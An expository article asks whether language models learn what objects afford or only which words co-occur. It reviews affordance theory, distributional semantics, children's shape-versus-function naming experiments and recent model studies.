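# Do language models learn what objects can be used for, or only which words occur together?

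## What an affordance is and what word statistics record

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular agent. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, give the example of a chair, which might afford sitting to a person but not to an elephant. People learn many affordances by handling things. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. It has never handled anything, but it can name sensible uses for most household objects. Psychologists, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether it has learned something about what objects permit or only which words people tend to write together. Either kind of learning would produce the same answer to an ordinary question, such as what a bucket is for, so researchers can tell them apart only by asking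 about objects and uses that people rarely write about.

### Affordance, function and custom

The American psychologist James J. Gibson, who coined the noun "affordance", defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, whether for good or ill, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception. He wrote that a surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, extended relative to the animal's size and rigid relative to its weight, which is why a pond holds up a water bug but not a horse. At knee height, such a surface also affords sitting. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so a bench that is a seat for one may not be a seat for the other. What the bench affords therefore depends on the agent's body as well as on the bench's own properties, such as rigidity and height. People seem to take their own bodies into account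 without effort. *Affordances*, an encyclopedia entry by Chemero (2024), reports that when the psychologist William Warren asked people in 1984 which stairs they could climb, their judgments were correct and varied with the length of their legs.

An affordance does not depend on what the agent wants, so an apple affords eating even to a person who has just had lunch. It also exists whether or not anyone notices it; Chemero points out that the device on which someone reads his entry affords throwing across the room. People can also get affordances wrong. Gibson describes adults who walk into closed glass doors, and crawling infants who would not venture onto a sheet of glass over a drop, although it would have held them. Because people can be wrong about what an object affords, there is a fact for a language model to get right or wrong, whatever people write about the object. Gibson's successors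 still argue over whether an affordance is a disposition of the object, as fragility is, or a relation between object and animal. On either view, a correct answer requires facts about both the object and the animal.

An artifact's function is what it is for, by design or custom, and is usually only one of its many affordances. Costall (2012), in *Canonical affordances in context*, criticized Gibson for conflating the two. A chair is for sitting on even while someone stands on it to change a light bulb, and someone unfamiliar with postal systems could not tell what a postbox is for by looking at it. The entry *Artifact* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plates, which are for holding food but also serve as saucers under potted plants or, in a stack, as weights to press moisture out of tofu. Philosophers disagree about whether an artifact gets its function from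 its maker's intention or from a history of people reproducing it for some effect. On either view, an artifact can keep its function after losing the corresponding affordance. For example, a bucket is still for carrying water after its bottom has rusted out.

Customary use, by contrast, is what people habitually do with a thing. Many bedroom chairs hold clothes most of the time, which no designer had in mind. Text records functions and customs far better than it records other affordances, because people write about what things are for and what they did with them, but not about uses nobody has tried. People also often leave out familiar facts because they are obvious, a tendency researchers call reporting bias.

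### From text to numbers

The idea that text can teach meaning goes back to the distributional hypothesis, which linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed in the 1950s. It holds that one can learn a word's meaning from the contexts in which people use it. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with *ongchoi*, or water spinach. Suppose a reader who doesn't know the word reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, is superb over rice and has leaves that go with salty sauces. The reader will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in the same contexts.

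The simplest way to make arithmetic out of this is to count. Take every occurrence of a word in a body of text, look at, say, the four words on either side, and tally what is there. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, *pie* falls near *cherry* 442 times and near *strawberry* 60 times, while *computer* falls near *digital* 1,670 times. Each word's row of tallies is a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with one dimension for every context word. Words with similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions, and the standard measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

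$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator grows when both words have high counts in the same columns. The denominator keeps a word from scoring higher just because it is more common. Since counts are never negative, the result ranges from 0, for words that share no contexts, to 1, for words whose counts are in the same proportions. On the six columns of counts that the textbook prints, *cherry* and *strawberry* score 0.97, even though *cherry* occurs with *pie* seven times as often as *strawberry* does. The score for *cherry* and *digital* is 0.02.

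Co-occurrence therefore covers two relations. Some words appear near each other, such as *coffee* and *cup*, even though coffee is nothing like a cup. Others appear in similar contexts, such as *cherry* and *strawberry*, and their vectors would be close even if no sentence had ever contained both. Through this second relation, a use associated with one object can become associated with another. *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) reproduces an analysis of speech addressed to young children in which *playdough*, which small children do eat, landed in a cluster of foods.

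Language models keep no such table of counts. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one); the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability. The measure of how far off the prediction was is surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

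A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers can use surprisal to compare two words in the same sentence without asking the model a question. They need to interpret the comparison carefully, because surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, and many unexpected acts are possible.

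A model trained to predict the next word is still learning from word statistics, and the entry *Distributional Semantics* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats large language models as a generalization of the older methods. That doesn't mean a trained model contains a list of word pairs, because training favours accurate prediction and counting pairs is only one way to achieve it. Most long sentences are new, so a record of past neighbours would predict them poorly, and a model does better if its internal numbers capture regularities that carry over from one sentence to another. A word's representation also changes with its surroundings. As Contreras Kallens and Christiansen explain, *ape* in a sentence about eating a banana gets a different vector from *ape* in "the fighter went ape mode". Similarly, the vector for *boot* can shift after a remark about a hole in the sole.

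Some evidence suggests that at least one large model relies on more than word co-occurrence. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics* (2026) tested whether models separate the properties that things have because of the kind of thing they are from properties that are merely common among them. For most of the models, the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each property was, which suggests that these models based their judgments on co-occurrence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, drew the distinction most clearly, though why it succeeded is unknown. The result bears on affordances only indirectly, because the test did not ask models to separate possible actions from impossible ones. It is still evidence against the idea that a model trained mainly on text can learn only which words occur together.

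A separate worry is that word statistics, however rich, relate words only to other words and so lack grounding, a connection between a symbol and the world through perception or action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem in 1990 with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad's target, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, was the symbolic AI of his day, programs that manipulate explicit symbols, but the worry can easily be restated for vectors. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking his students what the word *red* means. They know but cannot explain it, because they learned the word from red things. Models without such contact with the world still capture much about meaning, which Contreras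 Kallens and Christiansen call the "distributional paradox." Experiments on affordances mostly address whether a model's answers about buckets are correct, which is an easier question than whether its words truly refer to buckets.

### A bucket, a boot and a racket

Suppose an adult at a campsite has to carry water up from a stream and has a bucket, a rubber boot and a tennis racket. Anyone can see that the bucket is made for the job, the boot would work, and the racket would not. The invented numbers below represent how often each object's name appears near four context words in some body of text.

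| | *water* | *leak* | *shoes* | *ball* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 80 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| rubber boot | 10 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| tennis racket | 10 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

The *water* column distinguishes *bucket* from the other two words but doesn't distinguish *boot* from *racket*, which have 10 each. Comparing whole rows does. Each of the three vectors has length 90, so the cosine of *bucket* and *boot* is (80×10 + 40×40 + 10×80 + 0×0) / (90×90), or about 0.40, while the cosine of *bucket* and *racket* is about 0.15. Most of that gap comes from *leak*, because people complain about leaks in both boots and buckets. A language model's surprisal might show the same ordering. For example, after "he carried the water up from the stream in a", it might be 2 bits for *bucket*, 11 for *boot* and 16 for *racket*. These invented values would distinguish *boot* from *racket* without showing how the model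 came to distinguish them.

It could have done so in at least three ways. One is recall, which means answering from a stored pairing of an object's name with a use. Recall is enough for the bucket. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a knife: a model that has the word *knife* can answer that the object affords cutting without using any information about its rigid, sharp edge. For the boot, recall works only if somebody has written about carrying water in boots. In a very large body of text somebody probably has, which makes recall hard to rule out.

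Similarity transfer means giving an object a use because its name occurs in text in patterns like those of the names of objects that have that use. Jones and colleagues describe how a model might infer in this way that a warm thermos can press the wrinkles out of a skirt, but only if *warm thermos* occurs in patterns enough like those of *iron*. Language models do seem to extend properties partly in this way. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) examined how four models pass a property from a category to its members, and found that they drew on the similarity of the nouns as well as on category membership. Similarity also explained many of their mistakes, both properties wrongly granted and properties wrongly withheld. The table can produce a similar mistake. If we add a colander with invented counts of 70, 10, 0 and 0, its cosine with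 the bucket is 0.94, far above the boot's, even though a colander is full of holes and can't hold water.

Property inference is working out a use from the object's material, shape, size or structure. The boot can carry water because it is made of watertight rubber, closed at the sole and open at the top, and an adult can lift it when full. The racket and the colander can't, because water runs through their gaps, whatever words their names appear with. Jiang and colleagues credit Gibson with the idea that people reason from physical properties to possible actions, but Gibson held that people perceive the affordance directly and ordinarily do not notice the separate qualities. A model with only text cannot look at the boot, so inferring its uses from a description may be the nearest substitute.

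When the question names the boot, a correct yes is compatible with all of these. One remedy is to remove the name, as Jiang and colleagues did in a game of Twenty Questions. The model is given eight candidate affordances and must identify the one that a hidden object has, using yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. Without a name, the model can't directly recall a stored pairing of name and use, or infer a use from the words that occur near the name. The remedy is incomplete, because property words also tend to occur near particular words. *Hollow* and *watertight* presumably occur near *water*, so a model could partly succeed by matching descriptions to uses as it would match names.

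A stricter test would keep the words almost the same and change the fact, placing a hole near the top of the boot in one trial and near the toe in another. Recall would produce the same answer both times. Similarity transfer should produce nearly the same answer, since the two descriptions share almost all their words. Property inference would predict that the first boot can carry water up to the level of the hole and that the second soon runs dry. The colander is the complementary case, because its name is close to *bucket* but its structure is wrong for carrying water. Glenberg and Robertson used a related control in 2000, matching possible and impossible uses on word similarity. If a model's answers matched the positions of the holes across many unfamiliar objects, recall and similarity of names would be poor explanations of those answers. Mixed results would be harder to interpret, since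 a model could recall one use and infer another.

Researchers hold three main views on what language models will turn out to do, and why. Some think that people learn affordances by perceiving and acting with a body, and that word statistics preserve too little of that experience for a model to recover the affordances. Others think that people's writing contains a great deal of knowledge about what people can do with objects, and that a model that predicts text well enough will acquire it. A third group thinks that models repeat uses people have already found, and sometimes attribute them to objects with similar names, but do not discover new uses.

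## When children extend an object's name by shape and when by function

A child who has learned to call one object a bucket must work out which other objects, of different sizes, colours and materials, are buckets too. Judging by looks resembles similarity transfer, except that the child compares the objects themselves rather than texts that mention them. Judging by function often takes property inference. Everyday speech seldom shows whether a child is going by looks or function, because objects that do the same job usually look alike. For example, Gentner (1978), in *A Study of Early Word Meaning Using Artificial Objects*, observed that most things built to float resemble boats. Psychologists therefore build strange objects whose looks and functions suggest different names.

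### The novel-name task

An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it a made-up name, such as "dax." In many versions, the experimenter also demonstrates what the object does and lets the child try it. The experimenter then brings out two more objects, one with the same shape as the dax but a different function and one with the same function but a different shape, and asks which is also a dax. In a yes-or-no version, the child sees the test objects one at a time and says whether each is a dax. Because the name is made up, the child can't answer by remembering what other people call a dax.

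Truxaw, Krasnow and colleagues (2006), in *Conditions Under Which Function Information Attenuates Name Extension via Shape*, used a heart-shaped cushion that holds pins. The shape match was a heart-shaped piece of wood, and the function match was a rectangular block of dry foam. Foam holds pins because it is soft, so a child who names by function has to ignore the shape and either judge by the material or see someone stick a pin in.

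Some versions of the task leave function out. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published an influential one that set shape against size and texture. According to *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), they and later researchers found that from about the age of two, children prefer to extend a new name to solid objects of the same shape rather than the same size, colour or texture. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. But children give more weight to texture or colour when the object has eyes or isn't rigid, or when the experimenter says "some dax" instead of "a dax".

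*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* (Abdelrahim and Frank, 2024) pools published experiments. Its full meta-analysis covers 486 results from 71 papers and finds an average preference for shape of 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The results vary widely, and about 95% of the variation reflects something other than sampling error. Accounting for the children's age did not improve the statistical model, so claims that the bias grows or fades with age still rest on individual experiments. Small studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen if journals had rejected small studies with weak results. Most of the results (405 of 486) came from English speakers. Laboratories also run the task in different ways, as *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* (Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, 2019) describes.

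### Experiments in which shape won

Gentner was the first to test shape against function using made-up names. She built two toys, the "jiggy" and the "zimbo". The jiggy was a blue and yellow box with an orange face whose eyes and nose moved with a lever. The zimbo was a converted gumball machine that dropped jellybeans when a similar lever was moved. Fifty-seven people, from two-and-a-half-year-olds to adults, got to know both toys and their names through casual play. Each of them then saw a hybrid that looked almost exactly like the jiggy but, to their surprise, gave out jellybeans.

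Children between two and a half and five mostly went by appearance and called the hybrid a jiggy. Those in the middle years mostly went by function and called it a zimbo, and older participants mostly went by appearance again. The youngest children did want the jellybeans. They asked for the zimbo repeatedly and learned its name faster than the jiggy's. Gentner concluded that function affects which names children learn first, while form determines what they take the names to mean. Landau, Smith and Jones found a similar result in 1998. Preschool children extended an object's name by shape even when they had information about its function, whereas older participants were more likely to use the function.

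The young children in such studies may not really have understood the functions, and Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, found a way to check. Each of their objects had a large base with small parts attached. The "warb", for example, was a cylinder of chicken wire with three metal clips. Some participants learned that the clips hold pens, and others learned that one can look through the cylinder like a telescope. The test objects included one with the warb's clips on a new base and one with the warb's base and new parts. Twelve three-year-olds judged whether the name applied, and another twelve judged whether the objects were alike.

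Function made little difference to the children in the naming group. They extended the name to the object with the same parts 88% of the time when the parts performed the function and 75% of the time when the base did. They extended it to the object with the same base 30% of the time when the base performed the function and 23% of the time when the parts did. The children who judged likeness did use function. When the base performed the function, they accepted the object with the same base 75% of the time and the one with the same parts 35% of the time. When the parts performed it, they accepted the object with the same base 30% of the time and the one with the same parts 79% of the time. Undergraduates used function to judge both names and likeness.

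When a test object could perform the demonstrated function, children in the naming group tried out that function about nine times in ten. They did so much less often with the other objects. A child might thus use an object as a telescope and in the same minute deny that it was a warb. So a learner can know what an object can be used for and still not use that knowledge in naming it. Likewise, if a language model does not call a rubber boot a bucket, we cannot tell from that whether it has inferred that the boot can hold water.

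Smith and colleagues then mounted the same small parts on much larger bases. This led three-year-olds to extend the names by base instead of by parts. As before, it made no difference whether the base or the parts performed the function the children were shown.

### Experiments in which function won

Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues (2000), in *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts By Their Functions*, found the opposite with even younger children. In three experiments, they showed 112 two-year-olds objects whose functions followed simply and visibly from their structure. The children extended the new names by function after little time with the objects, even when they had to discover the function themselves. They also did so when every test object had a function of its own, so a simple preference for objects with functions over objects without them can't explain the result.

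A companion study, *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (Kemler Nelson, Frankenfield and colleagues, 2000), tested three factors that might affect how much four-year-olds rely on function. The children named by function more often when the function gave a plausible reason for the object's visible structure. Those who answered slowly used function more than those who answered quickly. Four-year-olds also took function into account more when they extended names than when they judged similarity, the reverse of what the three-year-olds with the warbs did. In younger children, it made no difference whether the task was to extend a name or judge similarity.

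Differences in how plausible the functions were may explain much of the conflict between laboratories' results. Children may look for a function that explains an object's structure. Gentner's hybrid had no such function, since nothing about a box with a face on it suggests that it dispenses jellybeans. The warb was a wire tube with clips. Using it as a telescope doesn't explain the clips, and using it to hold pens doesn't explain the tube. In *The role of the structure of parts* (2006), which fits this explanation, even young children extended a new name to objects that could perform the function and not to those that couldn't, although appearance constrained them more than it did adults.

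Infants too young to answer questions about names can still show whether function affects how they group objects. Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman reported in 2002 that demonstrations of a shared function helped infants of 14 and 18 months to group unfamiliar objects. Birgit Träuble and Sabina Pauen found in 2007 that infants of 11 and 12 months grouped objects by a particular part once they had seen what the part did. Shape also matters at this age, partly because infants use it to predict what an object will do. In a 2010 experiment by Susan Graham and Gil Diesendruck, 15-month-olds who learned that an object had a hidden property, such as making a sound when tapped, expected objects of the same shape to have it too.

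If children rely on shape because it usually indicates something else, they should stop relying on it when they have a good reason to think it doesn't. Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003), in *Children's Reliance on Creator's Intent in Extending Names for Artifacts*, tested this with three-year-olds. The children saw two objects of the same shape and heard why the shapes matched even though the maker intended the objects to be different kinds of thing. For instance, one object might have the same shape as the other because it was made to contain it. When children heard such an explanation, the shape bias disappeared.

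Another experiment in the same paper tested which kind of information about function has this effect. Some three-year-olds heard only the name of an object, some also heard what it could do, and some heard what it and both test objects were for. Only the last group preferred the function match. Diesendruck and his co-authors concluded that children extend names according to what they think the object's maker intended.

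Truxaw and colleagues noticed a flaw in this comparison. The children who heard about the maker's intentions had also heard the experimenter point out how each test object matched or differed from the named one, and the other children had not. Truxaw and colleagues separated the two influences with 154 children, nearly all of them three or four years old. Each child made four choices, and the table gives the average number of times they chose the shape match.

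| What the child heard about the named object | Test objects not compared | Test objects compared |
|---|---|---|
| Its name only | 3.27 | – |
| What it can do | 2.67 | 1.50 |
| What the experimenter uses it for | 2.69 | 1.75 |
| What it was made for | 2.52 | 1.59 |

Children chose the object with the same shape on 82% of trials when the experimenter didn't mention function, on about two-thirds when the experimenter did, and on about 40% when the experimenter also spelled out the comparison. It made no reliable difference whether the experimenter talked about the object's maker, its user or just a possible use. So three- and four-year-olds can name objects by function, but many of them need someone to draw their attention to it, and even then they often choose by shape.

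Makers' intentions seem to matter more when the objects are familiar. Kemler Nelson, Holt and Egan (2004), in *Two- And Three-Year-Olds Infer And Reason About Design Intentions*, showed children aged two to four objects from familiar categories that didn't work. Some had apparently been broken by accident, and others had extra features, apparently deliberate, that stopped them from working. At every age, children were more willing to give the usual name to the broken objects. None of the objects worked, so the children can't have been going by what the objects could currently do. They seem to have inferred what the makers intended, though no one told them how the objects came to be that way.

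### Habit of attention or reasoning about kinds

Smith and colleagues explain the shape bias as a habit of attention. By a 1999 count, more than 70% of the nouns a typical two-year-old knows refer to objects that resemble one another in shape. A child who repeatedly hears "This is a ..." while looking at such objects learns to attend to shape automatically whenever the phrase occurs, just as a practised reader cannot help reading a printed word when trying to name its ink colour.

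There is good evidence that experience can produce the shape bias. In 2002 Smith and several co-authors reported that they had spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of objects in categories defined by shape. Afterwards the children extended the names of new objects by shape as well. Image-recognition programs can acquire the same preference. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the children's task to such programs, and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) showed that simple networks develop a shape bias from a fairly small number of categories and examples. These networks have no beliefs about what makers intend, so a learner doesn't need such beliefs to acquire the bias, though children might still have them.

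The link between the shape bias and vocabulary is less certain. A 2004 study tested eight toddlers every three weeks and found that their attention to shape rose along with the rate at which they learned words. But *Infants' reliance on shape to generalize novel labels* (Graham and Poulin-Dubois, 1999) tested 73 infants and found that those with larger vocabularies relied on shape no more than the others did. That result does not fit well with a theory in which learning nouns creates the bias. The bias may also depend on earlier changes in vision. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* (Yee, Jones and Smith, 2012) studied children between 18 and 24 months and found that changes in how they recognize objects came before the bias.

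If a habit of attention leads children to extend names by shape, the hardest result to explain is the one with same-shaped objects that were meant to be different kinds. Hearing about the maker did not change the objects' shapes, so a reflex set off by a naming phrase should still have drawn the children to shape. The results with broken objects are nearly as hard to explain, unless the added features happened to change the objects' looks more than the damage did. A reflex account also doesn't predict that children who take longer to answer will rely more on function. It is easier to explain why two-year-olds named objects by function, because those functions depended on visible structure and the demonstrations could have made the working parts more noticeable.

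Diesendruck and his co-authors favour the rival explanation that children take an object's name to stand for a kind of thing and use shape as evidence of the kind. Things that people make for the same purpose usually share a shape, so shape is a good guide when a child knows nothing else. This explains why children stop relying on shape when they learn it is misleading, and why a broken object keeps its name.

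This account does not explain the warb results well. Three-year-olds who knew what the objects were for ignored that knowledge when naming them, and their answers changed with the size of the base, which has little to do with anyone's purposes. One can reply that the functions explained the objects' structure poorly, but children who judged likeness did use those functions. The table above raises a narrower problem, since information about the maker's intentions had no more influence than a remark about what the object can do. Children may therefore care about an object's function without caring much about who intended it.

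Truxaw and colleagues suggest a position between the two. Children may attend to shape by default, because shape usually indicates an object's core function even when they can't see what that function is, and set shape aside when somebody makes the function obvious. This seems to fit the results best, although it doesn't explain how the default arises and explains little about broken objects. On any of these accounts, a three-year-old can judge quickly by looks and has some ability to work out what a structure is good for, and small changes in the task determine which ability the experimenter sees.

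### The same task with models

Text-only models are the hardest to compare with children because they can't see shapes. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small language models on artificial sentences that named each object's shape, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Here *mundi* stands for the shape that all blickets share, while *zeppo* and *frell* stand for a colour and a texture that vary. The models chose the right shape word for familiar nouns every time, but with new nouns they scored between 50% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

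Cacioli reads this as a failure to learn that shape in general defines kinds. But the test required the models to match a particular shape to a noun that wasn't in their training text. Without an example of the new object, even a child with a perfect shape bias could only guess. Another result in the same paper is more informative. In texts where some kinds shared a texture instead of a shape, the models picked the right word 98% to 100% of the time when the sentence had its usual form, but only 14% to 24% of the time when the noun was the only clue. They had apparently learned which sort of word fills each slot in a sentence, but not which property goes with which noun. The largest model had about 26 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in commercial models, so the result may not apply to those.

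Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, can take a test much closer to the one given to children. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave such a test to versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. In one task a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. Overall, all three models favoured shape over colour, and in the naming tasks this bias was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. The models were more likely to go by colour if a description mentioned colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat word order as a hint about what the speaker finds important. Children also take hints from wording, as the difference between "a dax" and "some dax" shows, so this sensitivity is not in itself a sign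 of shallow learning. However, one phrasing of the question isn't enough to establish a model's bias.

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with people. They generated pictures of 90 animals and objects, some familiar, some hybrids and some wholly invented, and altered each picture in up to 20 steps. Five vision-language models and 30 adults saw an original with its made-up name and rated from 1 to 7 whether an altered version could have the same name. Changes to shape and parts affected both groups' ratings most, and changes to colour hardly affected them. The models were much more permissive than people. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

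Some of that permissiveness probably comes from a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it still answered "6" 30% of the time. The models were small or are now at least a generation old, and current ones may be stricter. The experiment is also weak evidence about function. Removing a part often stops an object from working, but the participants had no information about what the invented objects did, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they were responding to a loss of function or a change in looks.

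Names can even keep a model from examining a shape closely. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes models that had trouble matching unfamiliar squiggles across two images. Their matching improved after they were trained to give each squiggle an arbitrary name, though the training never involved comparing shapes. The models then relied on recall for a task that seems to call for inspection. In their written reasoning, they named the reference shape and chose the option with the same name, without mentioning visual detail.

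Adults use more than visual likeness when they extend a word. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which 520 adults learned a new word from one or three pictures and then picked out other things it could name. Vera measured the visual distance between pictures with eight trained image models, and by all eight measures adults were less likely to extend a word to pictures further from the examples. But the choice of examples also had an effect that distance did not capture. After seeing three Dalmatians, for example, adults extended the word to other kinds of animal only 1.1% of the time. After seeing three different animals, they did so 77.5% of the time, although the pictures were only modestly closer to the examples. Simple artificial learners that accepted anything within a fixed distance came fairly close to reproducing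 this jump, falling short by about one picture in twelve, but two learners that accepted equally many pictures could accept different ones. Visual likeness therefore predicts much of how people extend words, so it is hard to tell from a model's successes alone whether the model uses anything else.

These experiments with models set shape against colour, texture or distance, and none sets it against function, as the pincushion and the heart-shaped wood do. The nearest evidence comes from written stories. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether objects in short stories counted as a given artifact. The stories followed a design from research on people, and could include a defect in, for example, the maker's intention or the object's physical structure. Any such defect made GPT-4 less likely to apply the name, and defects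 closer to how the object actually worked had more effect than remote ones like the maker's intention. Someone who understood that an object works because of its structure, whatever the structure's origin, would answer in roughly this way. But a model could also have picked up the pattern from how people write about broken and badly made things. The stories also stated the defects, so GPT-4 did not have to work out from an object's material or shape that it would fail.

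## How children learn what an object is for and find new uses for it

The name a child gives an object is weak evidence of what the child thinks it is for, because children may notice what an object does but ignore this when naming it. A more direct method is to give the child a task and see which tool the child chooses.

### One demonstration is enough

In *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, Casler and Kelemen (2005) showed 48 children aged two to four a pair of unfamiliar tools that looked different but had working ends of the same size. The experimenter pushed one tool into a slot in a box, which turned on a light. She never used the other tool for anything, but she talked about it excitedly, had the child push it into a similar slot in its "holder", and put the tools' working ends together to show that they matched. Then she asked which tool the child needed to turn on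 the light and which to crush a cracker, though either tool could do both jobs.

The children usually chose the demonstrated tool for the light and the other tool for the cracker. The experimenter asked half of the questions one to three days later, and the answers hardly changed. The children also gave much the same answers when asked which tool their teacher, who had not seen the demonstration, would need. They apparently took the tool's function to be the same for everyone.

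The table below shows how often people chose the tool they had seen in use. It includes an earlier experiment from the same paper, in which the tool launched a toy out of a tube, and a later one with younger children.

| Age | Job they saw the tool do | Chose it for that job | Chose it for crushing food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Ringing a bell | 75% | 71% |
| 2 years (average 31 months) | Turning on a light | 77% | 31% |
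| 3 years | Turning on a light | 86% | 34% |
| 4 years | Turning on a light | 86% | 23% |
| 4 years | Launching a toy | 76% | 50% |
| 5 years | Launching a toy | 76% | 47% |
| Adults | Launching a toy | 90% | 13% |

In the experiment with the toy, the children did not reliably avoid the demonstrated tool when they had to crush a cracker. Casler and Kelemen suspect that eight similar questions in a row made the children doubt their answers and switch. But to launch the toy, children and adults chose the demonstrated tool 80% of the time, even when it was less familiar than the other tool, farther away or shut in a tightly closed container.

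In making these choices, children consider what they have seen somebody use a tool for, as well as what it affords. Simple copying doesn't explain the choices, because when the experimenter coloured a shape with one of two crayons and then offered the child both, most of the two- and four-year-olds took the other crayon. Affordances alone don't explain them either, because both tools afforded the same things. Captive capuchin and tamarin monkeys come closer to choosing by affordances alone. They are sensitive to the physical properties that make a tool work, but even after long training with one tool, they show no preference for it when another would do.

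In *Reasoning about artifacts at 24 months*, Casler and Kelemen (2007) tested whether the 24 toddlers in the table's first row had begun to form this habit. The toddlers went back to the demonstrated tool to ring the bell, but they used it almost as often to crush pasta. Casler and Kelemen conclude that children of this age expect tools to have functions but do not yet reserve a tool for one job. However, the results would be the same if the toddlers simply liked the tool they had seen used.

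What children are told about a tool can override what they could see for themselves. *The Essence of Artifacts* (Kelemen and Carey, 2007) describes experiments by Cara DiYanni and Kelemen in which three-year-olds had to crush a cookie with either a fluffy object or something like a pestle. Some chose the fluffy object, but only after hearing that it was made for crushing. Two-year-olds could not be misled this way. The three-year-olds had learned to trust what people say an object is for, which is usually sensible because an artifact's structure often doesn't reveal its purpose.

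### What children want to know

Children also ask about function without prompting. Kemler Nelson, Egan and Holt (2004), in *When Children Ask, "What Is It?"*, let 96 children aged two to four ask about unfamiliar artifacts. When a child asked "What is it?", the experimenter told some children the object's name and others its function. Children who heard the function seemed satisfied. Those who heard the name tended to ask something else, and over the session they began to replace "What is it?" with questions about what the object did.

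Knowing what an object is for also helps children remember its name. Kemler Nelson, O'Neil and Asher (2008), in *A Mutually Facilitative Relationship Between Learning Names and Learning Concepts*, taught 32 four-year-olds names for four objects, including a cherry pitter that they called a "pank" and used to make holes in Play-Doh. Half of the children saw and tried each object's function. The others heard an irrelevant fact, such as "I found this in a closet", and fitted the object onto its outline on a board, which drew attention to its shape. The experimenter said each name 14 times to both groups. After a short story, the children who had learned the functions recalled an average of 1.44 of the four names, while the others recalled 0.69.

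Three-year-olds who knew the objects' functions were not reliably better at producing the names, but when asked to point to the object with a given name, they got 3.56 out of four right on average. The others got 2.50, which was not reliably better than guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers answered four-year-olds' "What is it?" with either a name or an irrelevant fact. The children's next question was about function 49% of the time after a name and 24% after a fact. A new name seems to lead children to look for a function. The memory results are less conclusive, because what an object does may be more memorable than where somebody found it.

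### The design stance

Adults usually think an artifact is for whatever its maker intended. Psychologists call this the design stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Kelemen and Carey's example of a coffee mug, the designer's purpose explains why the mug exists, why it is closed at the bottom and open at the top, and why nobody makes one out of ice. The same shape lets the mug hold pencils, but that is not why it exists. Someone who takes the design stance can therefore distinguish the mug's function from its other affordances and explain both.

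Lance Rips found in 1989 that adults classified an object by its maker's purpose even when it looked like something else. They judged an object that looked like an umbrella to be a lampshade if its maker had intended it as one. But the intended purpose is not always enough. In 1992 Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson described a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, pulled by a team of dolphins. Adults did not accept it as a boat, even though it was made and sold to carry passengers over water.

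Kelemen and Carey reply that people also infer purpose from form, and that these participants probably didn't believe anyone would design a boat like that. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever form outweighs a stated purpose, a defender can say that people didn't believe the statement.

Researchers disagree about when children begin to reason in this way. In *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) told participants about objects made for one purpose and used for another. In one story, someone made an object for brewing tea and someone else now used it for watering flowers, and participants were asked whether it was a teapot or a watering can. Six-year-olds, like adults, went by the original purpose. Four-year-olds did not, and which use the story mentioned first affected their answers. They also almost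 never mentioned the object's origin when explaining their answers.

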